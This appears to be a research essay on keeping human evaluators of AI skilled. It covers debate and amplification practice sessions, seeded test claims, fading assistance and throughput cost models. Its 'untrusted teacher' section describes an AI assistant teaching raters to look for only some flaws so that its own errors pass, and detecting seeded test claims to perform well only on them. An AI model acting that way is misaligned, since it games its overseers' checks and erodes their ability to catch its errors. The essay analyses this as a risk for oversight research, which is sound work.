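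An existing tool for assessing documents such as research papers and grant proposals requires reviewers to finish their own evaluation before they can see the AI's (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025, *DOCUEVAL*). It then shows the two side by side, with the AI's reasons and the passages the AI relied on. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a simulated review of one paper, but didn't test whether it makes reviewers better at reviewing.

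### A debate session

Suppose specialists have already established that the evidence for the sports-drink claim is insufficient, so that the developer can use it for practice. A session could go like this:

1. The judge reads the claim and the trial report alone. She puts the chance that the evidence supports the claim at 70% and writes, "The trial was randomised and performance improved."
2. She says which of four changes to the trial would alter the right verdict. She wrongly picks the change from a running test to a cycling test.
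3. Alice and Bob each choose two quotations from the report, without comment. Alice picks the sentences about random assignment and better performance. Bob picks the words "trained athletes" and the trial's length of eight weeks. The judge writes down the objection she expects from Bob.
4. Alice and Bob state their answers and argue as in an ordinary debate. Bob says that a result in athletes may not hold for people who don't exercise, and also complains that eight weeks is short.
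5. The judge picks a winner, gives a new probability and names the objection that decided the matter.
6. She reads an explanation that a specialist wrote in advance. It says that the evidence is insufficient because of who took part, and that the trial's length makes no difference.
7. A week later, she judges a new claim alone.

For the last step, Trattner uses the claim that a reading app improves reading in adults learning a second language. The only randomised trial enrolled children, so the right response is again to withhold judgment.

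The question in step 2 has to come before the debate, because Bob's objection gives away the answer. In step 3 she has Bob's quotation but must work out for herself what is wrong with Alice's case, which is practice that ordinary debate doesn't give her. The raters who saw only quotations in the study by Jain and colleagues were in much the same position. In step 5 she can still practise telling a decisive objection from an irrelevant one, though no longer finding the flaw herself.

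Some practice claims should also be sound. If the trial had enrolled people who don't exercise, Alice would be right and Bob would have only weak complaints. Without such cases, the judge could do well by always siding with Bob.

Committing to an answer might make a judge stubborn. In the debate experiments on COVID-19 and unfamiliar technologies, a fair number of judges changed their minds after giving a first verdict. But every judge gave one, so the experiments can't show whether doing so made them less willing to change. A developer could test this by skipping steps 1 to 3 in a random share of debates and comparing the final verdicts.

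There is some evidence that the explanation in step 6 can have lasting effects if it teaches a general rule. Trattner cites studies in which school lessons or a podcast taught people rules for assessing claims about medical treatments, and the rules still helped them a year later. By contrast, when researchers followed up on corrections and similar measures against misinformation, the benefits had faded within weeks or months. This evidence is indirect, since the people in those studies weren't evaluating AI.

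### An amplification session

In amplification, the evaluator needs practice at thinking of good questions and at noticing when an answer from the AI assistant X doesn't fit.

1. She sees only the claim. Before X suggests anything, she splits it into three questions: was the trial randomised, did performance improve, and who took part?
2. She predicts each answer. She expects "yes", "yes" and "adults who do not exercise regularly", since the claim is about them.
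3. She writes down how she will combine the answers. If all three predictions are right, she will accept the claim.
4. X answers the questions one at a time, with a quotation for each. The third answer is "trained athletes".
5. She works out what the failed prediction means for the claim and decides that the evidence is insufficient.
6. She compares her questions with a specialist's, which also ask whether any other trial studied people who don't exercise.

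She can compare X's answers with her predictions. In ordinary amplification, she could read "trained athletes", add it to the list and move on. Here the answer contradicts her prediction. If she hadn't asked who took part, both of her remaining predictions would have come true and she would have accepted the claim. She would then have learned in step 6 which question she had missed.

This session is untested. The nearest evidence is the study by Kewenig and colleagues, in which workers who first broke down a task later wrote better AI-assisted briefs. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) is less encouraging. On questions where an AI had low confidence, it compares showing people the AI's top two suggestions with giving them help on subtasks. Where the AI's own answer was right, people with subtask help scored 25 percentage points lower than people with suggestions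 and, the published differences imply, about 8 points lower than people with no help. Where the AI was wrong, the two forms of help did not differ significantly. Splitting a question may therefore be good practice and still produce a worse answer, which is another reason to keep practice judgments out of the training data.

The developer could give her practice at doubting X by occasionally replacing one of its answers with a false one, such as "adults who do not exercise regularly" beside a quotation that mentions athletes. The developer would then correct the answer before passing the result on. Trattner cites research by Bahner and colleagues in which people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them.

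### Seeded items and airport security

Planting errors in real work is standard practice in airports. A security officer who misses a knife on an X-ray will rarely find out, and real weapons are so uncommon that she gets little practice at spotting them. Many countries therefore require Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, a message tells the officer when she has found a fake threat, taken too long to notice one, or raised an alarm when there was no fake.

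The same items give feedback and measure skill. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that officers in the United States must attend remedial training if their monthly score falls below a standard. It also cites field research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, and officers found the work more engaging. This is weak evidence of how much the system helps, because the airports may have differed in other ways and governments keep the performance data secret.

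Becker and colleagues tested the idea in the laboratory. People miss more targets when targets are rare, a problem that also affects radiologists. It should affect raters too, because they will see fewer errors as AI outputs improve. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Only one display in ten contained a T, and the students got no feedback. Mixing in 50 extra displays, each containing a T and followed by feedback, raised the share of Ts that students found in the ordinary displays, while false alarms stayed very rare.

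In later experiments, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were Ts, students got better at finding Ts and no better at finding Os. In another version, 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% the other:

| | Found without planted targets | Found with planted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Letter planted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Letter planted rarely | 66.9% | 69.9% (could be chance) |

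The improvement did not depend on feedback, though feedback may have helped with the rarer letter. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making a target seem more common, so people look for its features. This effect is closer to vigilance than to skill. The experiments didn't test whether the students' performance dropped again once the planted targets stopped.

The claims seeded for raters should therefore include every kind of flaw the developer cares about. If the flaws all concern who took part in a trial, raters may get no better at noticing that a trial measured the wrong outcome. As in the practice debates, some seeded claims should be sound, so that raters don't learn to reject everything.

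Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, explain how to score seeded items so that suspicion doesn't pass for skill. They use a standard measure of how well a person separates flawed items from sound ones:

d′ = z(share of flawed items caught) − z(share of sound items wrongly rejected)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In the earlier example, Tom began by catching 70% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejecting 30% of supported ones, so his d′ was 1.05. Six months later he caught 36% and wrongly rejected 20%, and his d′ had fallen to 0.48.

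Even a fall that large is hard to establish for one person. With 50 flawed and 50 sound claims in each test, as in the example, it could easily be due to chance. With 100 of each, it would just reach statistical significance, but at five seeded claims a day, Tom would need 40 working days to complete one test. Hofer and Schwaninger reached a similar conclusion about airport officers. They recommend combining data until the sample is large enough and using a large, representative library of fake threats.

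The developer also has to collect the results. The GAO, which audits the US government, found that individual airports were not sending complete Threat Image Projection data to the national database, which limited the data's use for training. The agency in charge issued new procedures in 2016.

### Help that fades

A rater who does well on seeded claims needs less help with practice judgments. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) cites Pea's account, in which fading, the gradual withdrawal of support, distinguishes teaching from ordinary assistance. Praxis itself, a tool for workplace learning, takes a simpler approach and limits the help a person can request once she starts an independent attempt, without estimating her skill.

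Adaptive help can also increase. In *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a tutor that gives more support when a learner gets stuck and less when she makes use of it. They contrast it with one tutor that simply answers and another that only asks questions.

In a debate, the help a judge gets before her first verdict could fade over time. In her first weeks, she would see an expert's full analysis of some practice claims. Later, Bob would highlight the words "trained athletes" without explaining them, and eventually she would get only the trial report. Bob would still make his full argument before her final verdict, so she would keep his help with the judgments that count.

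The amount of help should depend on what a rater can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, used people's performance in one phase to predict their unaided performance in the next. The predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for people who hadn't. A small number of unaided results can also mislead. If three correct answers in a row were enough to reduce help, a rater who was right only half the time would pass one time in eight.

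In *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 33 people fly a simulated racing drone while an AI shared the controls. One AI adjusted its help to the pilot's estimated skill and position on the course. Another reduced its help over time according to a fixed curve, and a third intervened only as much as needed to prevent failures. No group practised without AI. After about 40 minutes, unaided lap times had fallen by 27.9% with adaptive help, 11.3% with the fixed schedule and 6.2% with minimal intervention. In the abstract, the researchers call the gains over the other methods significant, but with 11 people per group, the p-values for these comparisons were between 0.09 and 0.16.

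Experienced evaluators may need a minimum amount of unaided practice more than a schedule for reducing help. Gan and Gan cite American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI-assisted work: a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. A fixed rule may be necessary because a good assistant makes practice look wasteful. In one of their simulations, an organisation with an excellent automated checker catches 99.3% of errors and sensibly stops paying for practice. When the checker fails, the organisation's staff at first catch only 21.5%.

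### Training an assistant to build skill

Developers usually train an assistant to improve the result the person gets with its help. They could instead reward it for what the person can do later without it. Wang and colleagues define such a reward as the learner's expected performance if the AI stopped helping immediately. Measuring this directly would have been slow, so they trained their coach on simulated learners whose skill could rise after both successes and failures. Nobody has a simulation of evaluators good enough to show how reading Bob's objection affects a judgment a month later.

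*Proximal State Nudging* avoids the need for a model of how people learn. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, developed it for driving, where an AI can share control of the car. It works as follows:

1. Drivers attempt the task from many positions and speeds, both with and without help.
2. For each situation, the system estimates how much help improves the result:

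   learnability = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

3. The system generates several paths the car could take and gives each a score:

   score = w₁ × average learnability along the path + w₂ × task reward

4. It steers the driver towards the path with the highest score.
5. It reduces its help in the most learnable situations. If α is the normal level of help and φ is learnability rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the new level is α(1 − φ). With α at 0.8 and φ at 0.75, help falls to 0.2.

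The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that people learn most from tasks they can do with help but not yet alone. Learnability is low for a gentle bend, which the driver can manage with or without help, and for a situation she can't handle even with help. The method is designed to update these estimates as the learner improves, but they stayed fixed in the experiments with people.

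Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on 60 people in driving simulators, half of them racing and half parking. In each task, ten people practised with the new method, ten with ordinary shared control and ten alone, and then everyone drove unaided. In racing, the new method improved lap times about five times as much as ordinary shared control did. People who practised alone improved their lap times even more, but they had more than twice as many collisions during practice and improved less in smoothness and similarity to an expert's driving. In parking, the clearest benefit came when people started from an angle they hadn't practised. Everyone took the final test in the same session as the practice, so the experiment didn't measure lasting skill.

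Safety is a good reason to avoid solo practice in a real car, but a rater can make mistakes on practice claims without hurting anyone. This method is therefore harder to justify for training raters, unless it teaches them more than practising alone with feedback would.

Applied to rating, the method could choose which practice claims to show. The following numbers are invented:

| Type of flaw | Correct alone | Correct with a quotation | Correct with the AI's verdict |
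|---|---|---|---|
| Treats an association as a cause | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| Extends a result to people nobody studied | 55% | 85% | 90% |
| Contains a subtle statistical error | 50% | 52% | 90% |

If the help is a quotation, the system will choose claims that extend a result to other people, where help adds 30 points. That is a sensible choice because the rater can nearly solve them. If the help is a verdict, the system will choose the statistical errors, where help adds 40 points, but the rater may be copying answers she doesn't understand. The learnability score measures how much help improves performance, so it is a reasonable guide to learning only when the rater can't copy the answer from the help.

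Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried something closer to evaluation. People chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person, sometimes with advice from a simulated AI that was right about three-quarters of the time. The researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help: none, an explanation only, a recommendation with an explanation, or advice on request. An algorithm then used these records to learn which help to give in each of 64 situations. The situations differed in the topic, the person's knowledge, how much she enjoyed effortful thinking, and whether the AI was right. The algorithm maximised

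reward = (1 − λ)p + λd

where p is 1 if the person's current answer is correct, and d is 1 if she later answers a question on the same topic correctly without AI. Setting λ to 0 trains the assistant for accuracy now, and setting it to 1 trains it for learning.

In experiments with 316 and 964 people, those who had the accuracy-trained assistant made better decisions than those who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. But one of the assistant's main methods was to withhold advice when the AI was wrong, and developers usually can't tell when the AI is wrong.

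Training the algorithm for learning mostly failed. In the first experiment, it beat training for accuracy only among people who didn't much enjoy effortful thinking, and even they learned no more than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the second, it had no detectable advantage for anyone. Buçinca and colleagues blame a weak training signal and the fact that none of the four kinds of help the algorithm could choose from reliably teaches. They had also cut the number of practice questions in the second experiment to make room for more test questions.

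A developer who also wants the judge to do well alone later could train a separate system to choose practice claims and decide when to show help. This would be safer than rewarding both debaters for the judge's later success. If they received the same bonus, one debater's gain would no longer be exactly the other's loss, and the argument for debate depends on that rivalry.

### An untrusted teacher

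An AI that teaches its own evaluators can influence which errors they miss, even without intending to deceive them. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant based on raters' scores on seeded claims, and those claims contain many flaws about who took part in a trial but none about what it measured. The assistant can earn the full reward by teaching raters to ask only about the participants. If the developer also trains the same model to write answers that raters approve, the model will do best by making errors it never taught them to notice.

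The best reply is to take the teaching material out of the AI's control. People who don't depend on the model should verify the seeded claims, write the explanations and decide which flaws to cover. A second AI is a poor substitute because, as Gan and Gan point out, a reviewer and a second model may rely on the same incorrect reference. The developer should also test raters on kinds of flaw that the assistant never sees in training. If scores rise on the flaws it teaches and fall on the others, the assistant is probably teaching raters to look for too narrow a range of flaws.

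This protects against kinds of error that somebody has anticipated. It doesn't stop the debaters from teaching the judge, who will pick up habits from hearing two hundred arguments regardless of the specialist's explanations. Rivalry between the debaters offers some protection, but not if both have the same blind spot. A capable assistant might also recognise seeded claims and be helpful only on those. Neither problem has a good solution yet.

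### When nobody knows the answer

The developer can give evaluators feedback only on claims with known answers, but it most needs their judgment on claims that nobody can settle. Evaluators might become expert at judging the practice claims without getting better at judging the unsettled ones.

Evaluators can learn general rules from known cases, which partly answers this objection. Debate also narrows a dispute to one step, and a specialist may be able to say whether that step follows even if she can't settle the whole question. Some questions are also answered later. If researchers run a trial in people who don't exercise, the developer can send the result to everyone who judged the drink claim, although a positive result wouldn't mean that those who withheld judgment on the earlier evidence were wrong to do so.

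Nobody yet knows whether skill on claims with known answers carries over to claims that nobody can check, and it may be impossible to measure this directly. Sandwiching could test it indirectly, by having evaluators practise on claims that specialists find easy and then judge harder claims that only the specialists can mark. Success would be some evidence that the skill carries over, but claims that even specialists can't check might differ in ways that prevent it.

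### A moving target

If evaluators keep improving, the data used to train reward models and imitations of the evaluator will mix judgments from different levels of skill. Suppose raters prefer the cautious answer about the drink 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards. A reward model trained on equal numbers of old and new comparisons will fit a preference rate of 55%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the cautious answer's reward will then be 0.20 higher than the other answer's. Training on only the new comparisons would make it 0.85 higher.

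A developer can account for changes in raters' judgment by dating every judgment, giving old ones less weight and using seeded claims to estimate how accurate raters were at the time. The original design for amplification already continually retrains the model that imitates the human. Raters also change without deliberate teaching, so a developer that ignores the problem still trains on shifting judgments and knows less about how they shift. The remaining difficulty is the cost of collecting new judgments to replace the old ones.

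### Resentment and gaming

Evaluators may dislike being tested, as employees have at companies that send their staff fake phishing emails. An employee who clicks the link gets a short lesson on what she missed. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) reports that studies disagree about whether this works, and that researchers have begun to question whether the unclear benefits justify the friction, mistrust and fatigue. Many organisations also threaten consequences for employees who fail.

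The lesson may also be too narrow. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) notes that people may learn to recognise one particular scam without changing how they judge emails in general. It also warns against comparing trained and untrained employees, because employees often receive training after doing something risky. A developer would make the same mistake by giving extra practice only to weak raters and then comparing them with everyone else.

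Airport officers have found planted threats engaging, which suggests that raters wouldn't necessarily resent seeded claims. A developer could tell raters that some claims are seeded, show them the explanation immediately and pay them for practice time. It could respond to low scores by offering more practice before considering penalties. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has tested whether they would keep raters willing to continue for months.

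Gaming is harder to prevent. A judge in a hurry can enter 50% as her first probability, write "not sure" as her reason and wait for the debate. The developer could pay for accurate first judgments on claims whose answers it already knows, so that a lazy answer lowers her pay, and add new claims before judges start sharing the answers. But a judge who secretly asks another chatbot for her first judgment could still earn the bonus without learning anything.

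## What productive difficulty costs in evaluator throughput

A judge who gives an honest first verdict before a debate spends time she could have used on another case. Seeded claims and explanations also take time. Whether a developer should accept this use of time depends on *throughput*, the number of usable judgments evaluators produce per hour, and on what the developer would lose later if the evaluators' skill declined. Researchers have measured parts of throughput but very little of that later loss.

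### Measured times

Jain and colleagues report how fast their raters checked sentences in each wave of experiments:

| Wave | Sentences | Help | Ratings per hour | Minutes per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 1,918 | None | 25.2 | 2.4 |
| Second | 611 harder ones | Nine of ten groups | 14.2 | 4.2 |
| Follow-up to the second | The same 611 | Search results and quotations | 14.8 | 4.1 |
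| Third | All 1,918 | Three of four groups | 13.0 | 4.6 |

The near doubling of time between the first two rows can't be attributed to help alone, because the sentences were also harder. The first and last rows cover the same sentences, and raters in the third wave worked about half as fast. Help probably explains some of the slowdown, but the published rates don't separate the groups. If the group without help had kept up the old pace, the other three groups would have averaged only about nine ratings an hour, so the raters had probably also become more careful.

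A chart of the second wave does separate them, for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. Every form of help made raters slower than working alone. Raters given search results without selected quotations were the slowest, yet they were hardly more accurate (68.7%) than those with no help (67.3%). A bonus for accuracy also slowed raters down without making them more accurate overall. Raters can evidently spend longer on a sentence without judging it better, so a developer shouldn't take slowness as a sign of learning.

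AI assistance can also save time. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. The court was likely to rule for the lender in these cases because the borrower hadn't responded. Some of the students had an assistant that gave a verdict on each requirement, with quotations linked to the page they came from. The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others and spent 12.8 seconds (25.9%) less on each requirement. That implies a case took about 4.3 minutes with the assistant and 5.8 without it.

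The assistant saved the most time when students had to search for a fact. Checking the date of the borrower's last payment took 34% less time with the assistant, while checking for a copy of the credit agreement took only 7% less. This may explain why the two studies disagree. A case file averages about 55 pages, so a link to the right page saves the student a search she would otherwise have to do. Someone checking a single sentence can often decide quickly, and the help gives her more to read. Worledge and colleagues found some over-reliance on wrong recommendations, but they didn't test whether the students could review cases equally well once the assistant was gone.

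Neither study made the work deliberately harder. The best figures on the effect of doing so come from writing tasks. In Chen and Gero's experiment, a paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with an ordinary chatbot. A version that required long prompts added 3.41 minutes and one that only asked questions added 2.96, so both roughly doubled the time. Some participants thought the long prompts weren't worth the effort, and one objected to supplying 100 words to get 50 back.

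The extra time that difficulty adds may shrink with practice. In the study by Singh and colleagues, writing a hint before seeing the AI's took about 2.5 times as long as the other methods the first time, but only about 1.25 times as long the second. The students may have learned the routine, which would be a real gain in speed, or they may have put less thought into a draft they knew they would soon revise, which would mean they were skipping the practice. Singh and colleagues couldn't time the first draft separately, so they can't tell which it was.

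People can also recover the extra time in later work. In Su and colleagues' experiment, writers who had to earn access to their chatbot made up the lost minutes when they judged passages about the same sources.

### A simple cost model

Suppose an ordinary judgment takes c₀ minutes and an effortful one takes c₁. If a share f of judgments are effortful, then a budget of B minutes yields

judgments = B / (c₀ + f(c₁ − c₀))

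The next table uses a 40-hour working week and invented times of 2 minutes for an ordinary judgment and 5 minutes for an effortful one.

| Effortful share | Average minutes per judgment | Increase in time | Judgments per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | – | 1,200 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 15% | 1,043 |
| 25% | 2.75 | 37.5% | 873 |
| All | 5.0 | 150% | 480 |

If an effortful judgment takes 2.5 times as long as an ordinary one, as it did with the first hint, making one judgment in ten effortful reduces the developer's output by 13%, and making all of them effortful reduces it by 60%. With the second hint, an effortful judgment took about 1.25 times as long, so making one in ten effortful would add only 2.5% to the average time.

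Seeded items cost more, because the developer already has the answer and gets no new label. Suppose that one item in ten is a seeded claim, that the rater judges it the effortful way, and that she then reads an explanation for a minute. The average time per item is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (5 + 1) = 2.4 minutes

She gets through 1,000 items in the week and produces new labels for 900 of them, 25% fewer than the 1,200 she would have produced otherwise.

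Adding practice may reduce throughput proportionally less in debate than in routine labelling, because debates already take longer to judge. Five extra minutes would more than triple the time for a two-minute rating but add only a quarter to the time for a debate that takes 20 minutes to read and judge.

### How much better the judgments would have to be

A developer that loses a quarter of its labels needs the rest to be better. If raters' errors are random and independent, the strength with which a large yes-or-no vote points to the right answer depends on

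n × (2a − 1)² / (4a(1 − a))

where n is the number of judgments and a is their accuracy. At 70% accuracy, each judgment contributes 0.19. At 72.5%, it contributes 0.25, about a third more. So 900 judgments at 72.5% are worth about as much as 1,200 at 70%, and the seeded claims in the example pay for themselves if they make raters 2.5 points more accurate.

A gain of 2.5 points is a modest target. In a study by He and colleagues, medical trainees gained far more than that from 15 scans with an AI, but they were beginners and took the test in the same session. Nobody has shown that seeded claims produce a lasting gain of even that size in professional raters.

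The formula overstates the value of additional labels when raters share an error. If most of them prefer the answer that makes the unsupported claim about the sports drink, collecting another 300 comparisons will only reinforce that error in the reward model. A developer would then gain more from teaching raters to ask who took part in the trial than from collecting any number of extra labels.

### How skill and reliance could change together

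These calculations treat a rater's skill as fixed apart from the gain from practice. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model what happens when skill and reliance on AI keep affecting each other. A person does many similar tasks and delegates some of them entirely to an AI. Her skill θ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect, and p is the share of tasks she delegates. The AI's skill is θₐ. Two equations describe how fast her skill and delegation change:

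rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is what she gains from the tasks she does herself. She gains more when she has more left to learn. The term Δpθ is what she loses through lack of practice, and Δ sets the strength of this loss. In the second equation, the squares measure how far she and the AI fall short of perfect. She delegates more when the AI does better than she does and less when it does worse, and κ sets how quickly she adjusts. The factors in front of the brackets keep θ and p between 0 and 1.

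For example, let the AI's skill be 0.8 and the decay strength 2. A person with skill 0.7 who delegates 20% of her tasks gains 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 from practice and loses 2 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.28 through disuse, so her skill falls. Because the AI is better than she is, she also delegates more, which makes her skill fall faster. If she delegated only 10%, she would gain 0.27 and lose 0.14. Her skill would rise, but she would still delegate more over time, and her long-term skill would depend on whether she overtook the AI before delegation left her with too little practice.

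In the long run, almost everyone in the model either becomes perfectly skilled and delegates nothing, or delegates everything and loses all their skill. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome, so two people who start close together but on opposite sides of it will drift far apart.

The boundary passes through a tipping point, where the person is exactly as skilled as the AI and her gains and losses cancel out. The share she delegates there is

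(1 − θₐ) / (1 − θₐ + Δθₐ)

With a decay strength of 2, this share is 33% for an AI with skill 0.5 and 5% for an AI with skill 0.9. The person at the second tipping point is already very good, so practice can teach her little more, but she can lose a lot of skill without it. People who are less skilled than the AI tip at the same share or a lower one. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI never raises this share, and conclude that independent practice matters most early on.

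They also prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI will eventually produce worse results with it than she would have without it, even if she does better at first. A better AI can make the early advantage last longer. If this is true of evaluators, a developer that tests an assistant for a month could see only the initial advantage.

This last result follows almost directly from the model's assumption that a person who always works alone improves until she is perfect. She is then bound to overtake any imperfect AI. Real raters may never do so, particularly if nobody tells them which of their judgments were wrong. The model also assumes that people can see whether they or the AI did better, which a rater can't do without feedback. If she learns from seeded claims that the assistant does better than she does, the second equation implies that she will rely on it more.

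Huang and Vishnoi tried several variations of the model. In one, people can learn from the AI's output, and those who delegate everything keep some skill, but there are still two long-run states. They describe the model as a guide to general patterns and didn't fit it to data from people. The decay strength of 2 is a default value for their charts. With a strength of 0.1, the tipping point for an AI with skill 0.9 would be 53% instead of 5%.

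### What the model implies for a practice budget

A developer has an option that the people in the model lack, because it can decide how many items a rater judges without help. Huang and Vishnoi show that if the delegated share stays fixed, there is no tipping point and everyone ends up at the same level of skill. If a rater works alone on a share f of items and copies the AI on the rest, that level is

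long-run skill = f / (f + Δ(1 − f))

| Share judged alone | Decay strength 2 | Decay strength 0.1 | Decay strength 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.99 | Almost 1 |

A rater who judges one item in ten alone could keep nearly all of her skill or lose nearly all of it, depending on the decay strength, which nobody has measured in evaluators. A value of 2 means that, at middling skill, full delegation destroys skill twice as fast as full practice builds it. This is hard to reconcile with the colonoscopy studies, which found little sign that experienced doctors lost a skill they had taken years to build, although those studies may have been too short to tell. A lower value seems more plausible for experienced raters, and a small share of unaided work could then be enough to maintain their skill.

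Developers could measure the decay themselves. Huang and Vishnoi show how to estimate it from repeated tests of a person's skill and records of how much she delegates, using made-up data as an illustration. The tests must use randomly chosen tasks done without AI, because people who choose which tasks to do alone may keep the easy ones and look more skilled than they are. The items on which a developer hides the assistant to track raters' unaided accuracy would work as these tests, so the same minutes would provide both practice and measurement.

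Another way to reduce delegation is to make it less attractive. In the model, adding a penalty for delegating has the same effect as making the AI look weaker. An AI with skill 0.9 has a loss of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If the extra effort of using it feels like a further loss of 0.24, people will rely on it no more readily than on an AI with skill 0.5. Requiring raters to give a reason before they see the assistant's verdict adds this kind of effort, as long as they can't enter an empty reason.

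### Where to spend the difficult minutes

A developer that can afford to make a tenth of judgments effortful has to decide which tenth.

Choosing items at random gives a fair picture of what raters can do alone and keeps them from predicting when they will have to think. But most of their effort then goes to items the AI gets right. In Jain and colleagues' full set of sentences, the AI was wrong about 12% of the time.

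Choosing items where the AI is unsure directs effort to where human judgment adds the most. A hundred of the 280 least certain sentences would contain about 40 AI errors. At the speeds in the first table, people would need about 76 hours to rate all 1,918 sentences once, but about 19 hours to rate only those 280 with quotations and let the AI rate the rest by itself. Ten of the 57 hours saved would be enough for 100 six-minute practice claims.

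Sending only some cases to human reviewers works better when the AI's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that answer questions about patients' records, with some answers accepted automatically and the rest sent to a human reviewer. On their own, two of the agents were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time. To reach a reliability of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second only 29.6%, presumably because the second agent's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. Chatrath and colleagues look for the cheapest arrangement that meets the target, counting the cost of running the agent and of human review. They don't count the practice that reviewers get as a benefit, so their method favors leaving reviewers as little to review as possible.

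Uncertain items also have drawbacks as practice. They often lack verified answers, so the rater may not find out whether she was right, and many will be too hard for a beginner. They also exclude the AI's confident errors. Of its roughly 236 errors on the full set, only about 111 were among the 280 least certain sentences. A rater who has to think hard only when the AI is unsure gets no practice at catching the other 125 or so, which nothing else will flag.

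Reserving the effort for **new evaluators** makes sense if people learn most at the start, and it fits Huang and Vishnoi's conclusion about early practice. If newcomers make a fifth of all judgments and half of theirs are effortful, the overall share is 10% and the average time rises by the same 15% as before. But the skill they gain will fade if they later spend years approving an assistant's verdicts, so experienced evaluators also need some unaided work.

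**Separate training time** lets the developer use claims with verified answers and explain them properly, without affecting live judgments. It takes no more rater time than mixing seeded claims into the working day. In the example, a practice claim with its explanation takes six minutes either way, as long as three ordinary judgments. Training sessions suit worked examples and discussion, while seeded claims space out the practice and keep raters alert. An effortful judgment on a real item adds only three minutes and still produces a label, but usually nobody can tell the rater whether she was right.

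No experiment has compared these four plans. On present evidence, the most sensible combination would start newcomers with training sessions, then give all raters a small random stream of seeded claims. When the AI is unsure about an item, raters would judge it alone first, then get whatever help makes the final verdict most accurate. Practice would then never lower the quality of the most important labels, but it would reduce their number.

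### When speed should come first

Some raters leave before their improved accuracy makes up for the time they spent practicing. Suppose ten hours of training raise a rater's accuracy from 70% to 72.5%, which makes each of her judgments worth a third more. She then has to work another 30 hours to make up for the ten spent training, and longer if the gain fades. In Jain and colleagues' first wave, participants made an average of 42 ratings each, which took less than two hours. For a pool like that, a developer should choose the help that gives the best verdicts immediately, unless it expects the same people to return.

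The same reasoning applies to a two-week task, unless the raters will use the skill in their next task. It also applies when most errors are careless slips, because several quick judgments from different people will correct those with less rater time than training will.

Speed is a poor goal when mistakes are serious and nobody else will catch them. According to Worledge and colleagues, staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County spend about four minutes on each debt-collection case. Trained research assistants who applied detailed guidelines took 14.1 minutes. In a random sample of 92 cases, the assistants found six with defects that should have prevented a ruling for the lender, but the court had rejected none. Reviewing up to 30,000 cases a year at the assistants' pace would take about 5,000 more hours of staff time, which is why the court is interested in AI help.

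The case for maximizing throughput alone is strongest when an AI rater is more accurate than people on every kind of item the developer can identify, because most raters then no longer need practice. The few who still check the AI rater do need practice, but it adds little time overall. If 10 of a developer's 200 raters did this checking and made half their judgments the effortful way, the average time per judgment across all 200 would rise by less than 4%.
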